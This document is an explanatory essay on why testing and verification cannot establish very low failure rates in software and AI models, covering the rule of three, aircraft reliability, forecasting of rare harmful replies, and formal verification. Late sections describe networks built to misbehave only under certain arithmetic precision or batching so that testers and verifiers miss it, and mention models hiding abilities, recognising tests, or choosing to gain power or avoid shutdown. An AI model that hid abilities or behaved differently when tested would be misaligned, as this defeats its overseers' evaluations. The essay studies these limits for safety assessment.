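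The delivery charge function is small enough to test on every possible input. If the shop takes orders of up to $1,000.00, there are 100,001 possible amounts in cents, each with standard or express delivery. A computer can check all 200,002 combinations in under a second.

Programmers rarely go that far, because they can read the code. The function has two conditions, which sort orders into three groups: express, standard at $50.00 or more, and standard below $50.00. Every order in a group gets the same charge, so testing one express order and two standard orders, at $49.99 and $50.00, is enough to check all the others. The tests alone would not justify that conclusion, since a function with an extra line that overcharged orders of exactly $73.12 would pass the same three tests. The programmer has read the function and knows it has no such line.

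Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence applies equally to code and to models if the tester has only test results. Unlike someone testing a model, a programmer can usually add an argument about the untested inputs.

Unlike most models, the toy phishing filter has few enough possible inputs to test them all. It takes three yes-or-no facts, so a tester can list its output for each of the eight combinations. The list shows exactly what the filter does, but not how much phishing it will miss. A filter that reads an email's text has far too many possible inputs to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible emails of 100 tokens.

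The tester also can't sort those emails into groups that the model treats alike, because the same code runs for every email and nobody can read the groups off the weights. A network can even classify two images differently when people can't tell them apart. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes such pairs as adversarial inputs.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what calculations a network's weights perform, might one day supply the missing argument. Suppose researchers showed that a filter finds the address behind each link, compares it with the displayed address, and quarantines the email if they differ. A few tests could then stand for many emails, as they do for the delivery charge. But the researchers would also have to show that no other part of the network can override this comparison on any email,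 not just explain how the model reached its verdict on some of them. This is the equivalent of checking for the extra line about $73.12.

### The rule of three

Without such an argument, the tester has to rely on statistics. Suppose the company asks its chatbot 3,000 questions and finds no dangerous advice in the replies. The usual standard error is then zero, so the company needs a different calculation to get an upper limit on the rate of dangerous advice.

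Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 10%.

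If customers use the chatbot a million times a day, the bounds look like this:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The company's 3,000 clean replies are therefore compatible with 1,000 pieces of dangerous advice a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company needs about three million clean replies. At one minute per reply, a person would need 50,000 hours to check them, or about 25 years of full-time work.

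If one of n trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need roughly 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to keep the bound at 0.1%.

### What weakens the bound

The rule assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 30 questions, each asked 100 times. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice every time to certain questions and never to others, the company has effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is 10%. Real cases fall between this extreme and full independence, as they do for the error bars on grouped questions.

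The rule also assumes that whoever checks the replies notices every failure. If a second model checks them and misses 20% of the failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or 0.125% for 3,000 trials. If it always misses one type of failure, the test gives no bound on how often that type occurs.

The guarantee holds only if the trials resemble the questions that customers ask, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for a question that breaks the chatbot. Even if the chatbot fails on only one in a million ordinary questions, that may not stop an attacker who can find a failing question and ask it repeatedly.

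Changing the model has the most drastic effect, because the earlier trials were run on a different system. This is a problem when developers fix a failure that a test found. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the same problem in conventional software, where a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without failure. After retraining its chatbot, the company likewise has to restart its count of trials from zero.

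### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers ran into these limits with aircraft computers. A common target for a critical system is fewer than one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years at that rate, so the target is not too strict.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check such a target by testing. Software doesn't wear out, but unpredictable inputs trigger its faults, so an engineer can treat the times of its failures as random. Butler and Finelli set the target at a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours.

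| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by another route. They calculate that if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An engineer who expects a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must have been almost as confident before the test.

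Engineers have tried to predict a program's reliability from the bugs they have already found and fixed. The program fails less often as they remove bugs, so they fit a curve to that trend and extrapolate. The trend soon flattens, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military command system described by Littlewood and Strigini, testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

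Redundancy could give a stronger guarantee if separately written versions of a program failed independently. Suppose three teams each write a version, and the computer follows the majority. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and far more of them failed together than would be expected if their failures were independent. Testing can't establish independence either. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could run them for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

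A company faces the same difficulty if it has a second model screen the chatbot's replies. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 replies and the screening model misses one in 1,000 dangerous replies. The combined failure rate is one in a million only if the screening model is no more likely to miss this chatbot's dangerous replies than the ones it was tested on. Checking the combined rate directly would still take three million trials.

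Some systems are easier to test than aircraft. Butler and Finelli note that if a program receives only one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A chatbot is closer to this case, since a company can send it thousands of questions at once. Littlewood and Strigini look back at their own earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but say that doubts about the test harness and the oracle then matter more than the number of trials. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software's reliability in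 some cases, though probably not all.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

Recording each reply only as safe or dangerous discards information. A question that produced a safe reply might have had a one in 10,000 or a one in a billion chance of producing a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each question's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, and use these probabilities to predict failures in a much larger number of questions.

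1. The tester collects perhaps 1,000 questions of the kind the model will receive in use.
2. For each one, the tester measures the elicitation probability. If the behaviour is writing one particular harmful sentence, the model's own token probabilities give the answer in a single calculation. Otherwise the tester samples many replies and counts.
3. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n exceeds. The tester takes the ten highest probabilities and fits a straight line to −ln(−ln Q(n)) against ln n.
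4. Extending the line gives Q(n) for numbers of questions that nobody has tested.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which that factor is 0.75:

| Questions | −ln Q | Chance of a harmful reply to the riskiest question |
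|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 3.80 | 1 in 45 |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 questions would almost certainly see no harmful replies. According to the forecast, however, a million questions would probably include one that produces a harmful reply about once in 45 tries.

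Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 questions for each substance, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the risk of the riskiest question among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

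Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 replies to each question and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest question would produce the keyword in more than half of its tries.

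They also forecast whether any of thousands of system prompts would lead a model to choose a harmful option, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when no prompt in the small sample had made the harmful option the more likely choice, which is when forecasting matters most. A model may also behave differently in a real task than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

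The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model or customers who find new uses for it. It also assumes that the ten highest probabilities already follow the pattern of the rarest cases. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts covering at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, but they expect the trend to continue to the billions that popular chatbots receive. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation applies here, because a model that predicts moderately rare failures well may be wrong about much rarer ones, and checking those predictions would require the testing that the method was meant to replace.

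Still, this method has some evidence behind it, whereas nobody has run the three million trials. A developer has good reason to delay a release if the method predicts frequent failures, but a prediction of almost no failures is much weaker support for releasing the model.

### Proving that a network behaves

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that covers every input in some range. For an image classifier, the usual claim is that no small change to a given picture will alter its label. "Small" might mean that each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most 0.1. This is a metamorphic relation, like expecting the same output after changing the sender's name in an email, except that the proof covers every such change, not just those a tester tried.

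A verifier can build the proof by calculating the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose the last step of a network computes the score 2x − y and labels the picture a "3" if the score is positive. If changes to the pixels can move x only between 0.4 and 0.6, and y only between 0.1 and 0.3, the score must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so the label can't change. Over many layers, the calculated ranges often become much wider than the true ones, and the verifier may then be unable to decide whether the label can change. Some verifiers always reach an answer, but the computation they need can grow enormously with the size of the network.

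Jia and Rinard used a verifier of this second kind on networks with only four layers, the last two with 100 and 10 neurons. It could prove the claim for about 95% of test images of handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1, and for about 45% of small colour photographs with changes of less than 0.01. The verifier was so slow that they used only 32 images from each collection in their main experiment.

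Even a successful proof covers little of what users care about. It shows that the model gives the same label to all pictures close to one chosen picture, but that label may be wrong. Proving that the chatbot's answers are correct would require a complete specification, which nobody has.

### When the proof is about a different network

Most verifiers use a model of the network with exact real arithmetic, but chips round their results. Jia and Rinard looked for images where this rounding makes the verifier's result wrong. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove that no permitted change would alter its label, then searched for a permitted change that brought the score as close as possible to the boundary. Finally, they made random changes of less than a millionth to the pixels, so that rounding could push the score over the boundary. They tested five standard ways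 of running the same networks on ordinary processors and GPUs. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an altered image that received a different label, although the verifier had reported that none existed.

Those pictures lay extremely close to the boundary, so an ordinary user would hardly ever meet one. The danger is greater if an attacker supplies the weights. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect how a computer does its arithmetic. One of their hidden neurons computes

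16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

In 32-bit arithmetic, the 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. A digit classifier connected to this neuron was designed to work normally at one precision and give wrong labels at the other. Its accuracy was 98.11% at the first precision and 0.11% at the second.

The output of other versions depended on the order of addition. One scored 0.11% on a GPU when it processed images singly and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time, so a tester who used batches of ten would have found nothing wrong. Szász and colleagues then ran eight verification programs on the networks, some in several set-ups. None of them detected the precision trick or the hardest of the three order tricks, although that order trick did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried.

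Checking the proof with more precise arithmetic doesn't help, because the proof still describes a network that the chip isn't running. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that use only coarsely rounded numbers, so that the verifier and the chip can compute exactly the same results. Szász and colleagues point to deterministic systems. If the verifier is given the precision, the rounding rules and the order of every addition, it can calculate ranges that include the chip's real results. Such a proof would be valid only for that configuration, and changing the kernel could invalidate it.

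### Judging a risk that nobody can afford to observe

A company can't estimate the rate of the worst failures by waiting for a few to happen. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of one such failure, catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model has aims its developers did not intend. It argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that its assessments made severe hidden misalignment unlikely, and that experience with earlier models supported the same conclusion. It also acknowledged that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

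Littlewood and Strigini's analysis shows that a good record alone proves little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models in a row would give 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next one is unsafe. Anthropic has other evidence, but the argument that its next model is safe has to depend mostly on that evidence.

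Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's reasoning in October. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

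Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

Evidence that a model lacks a capability can cover untested situations, much as reading the code that calculates a delivery charge can. If a model can't carry out an attack, no input will make it succeed. Testers still have to establish that the model can't do it, rather than that it failed or held back during the test. The argument applies only to models with those limits, so a more capable successor will need a different one.
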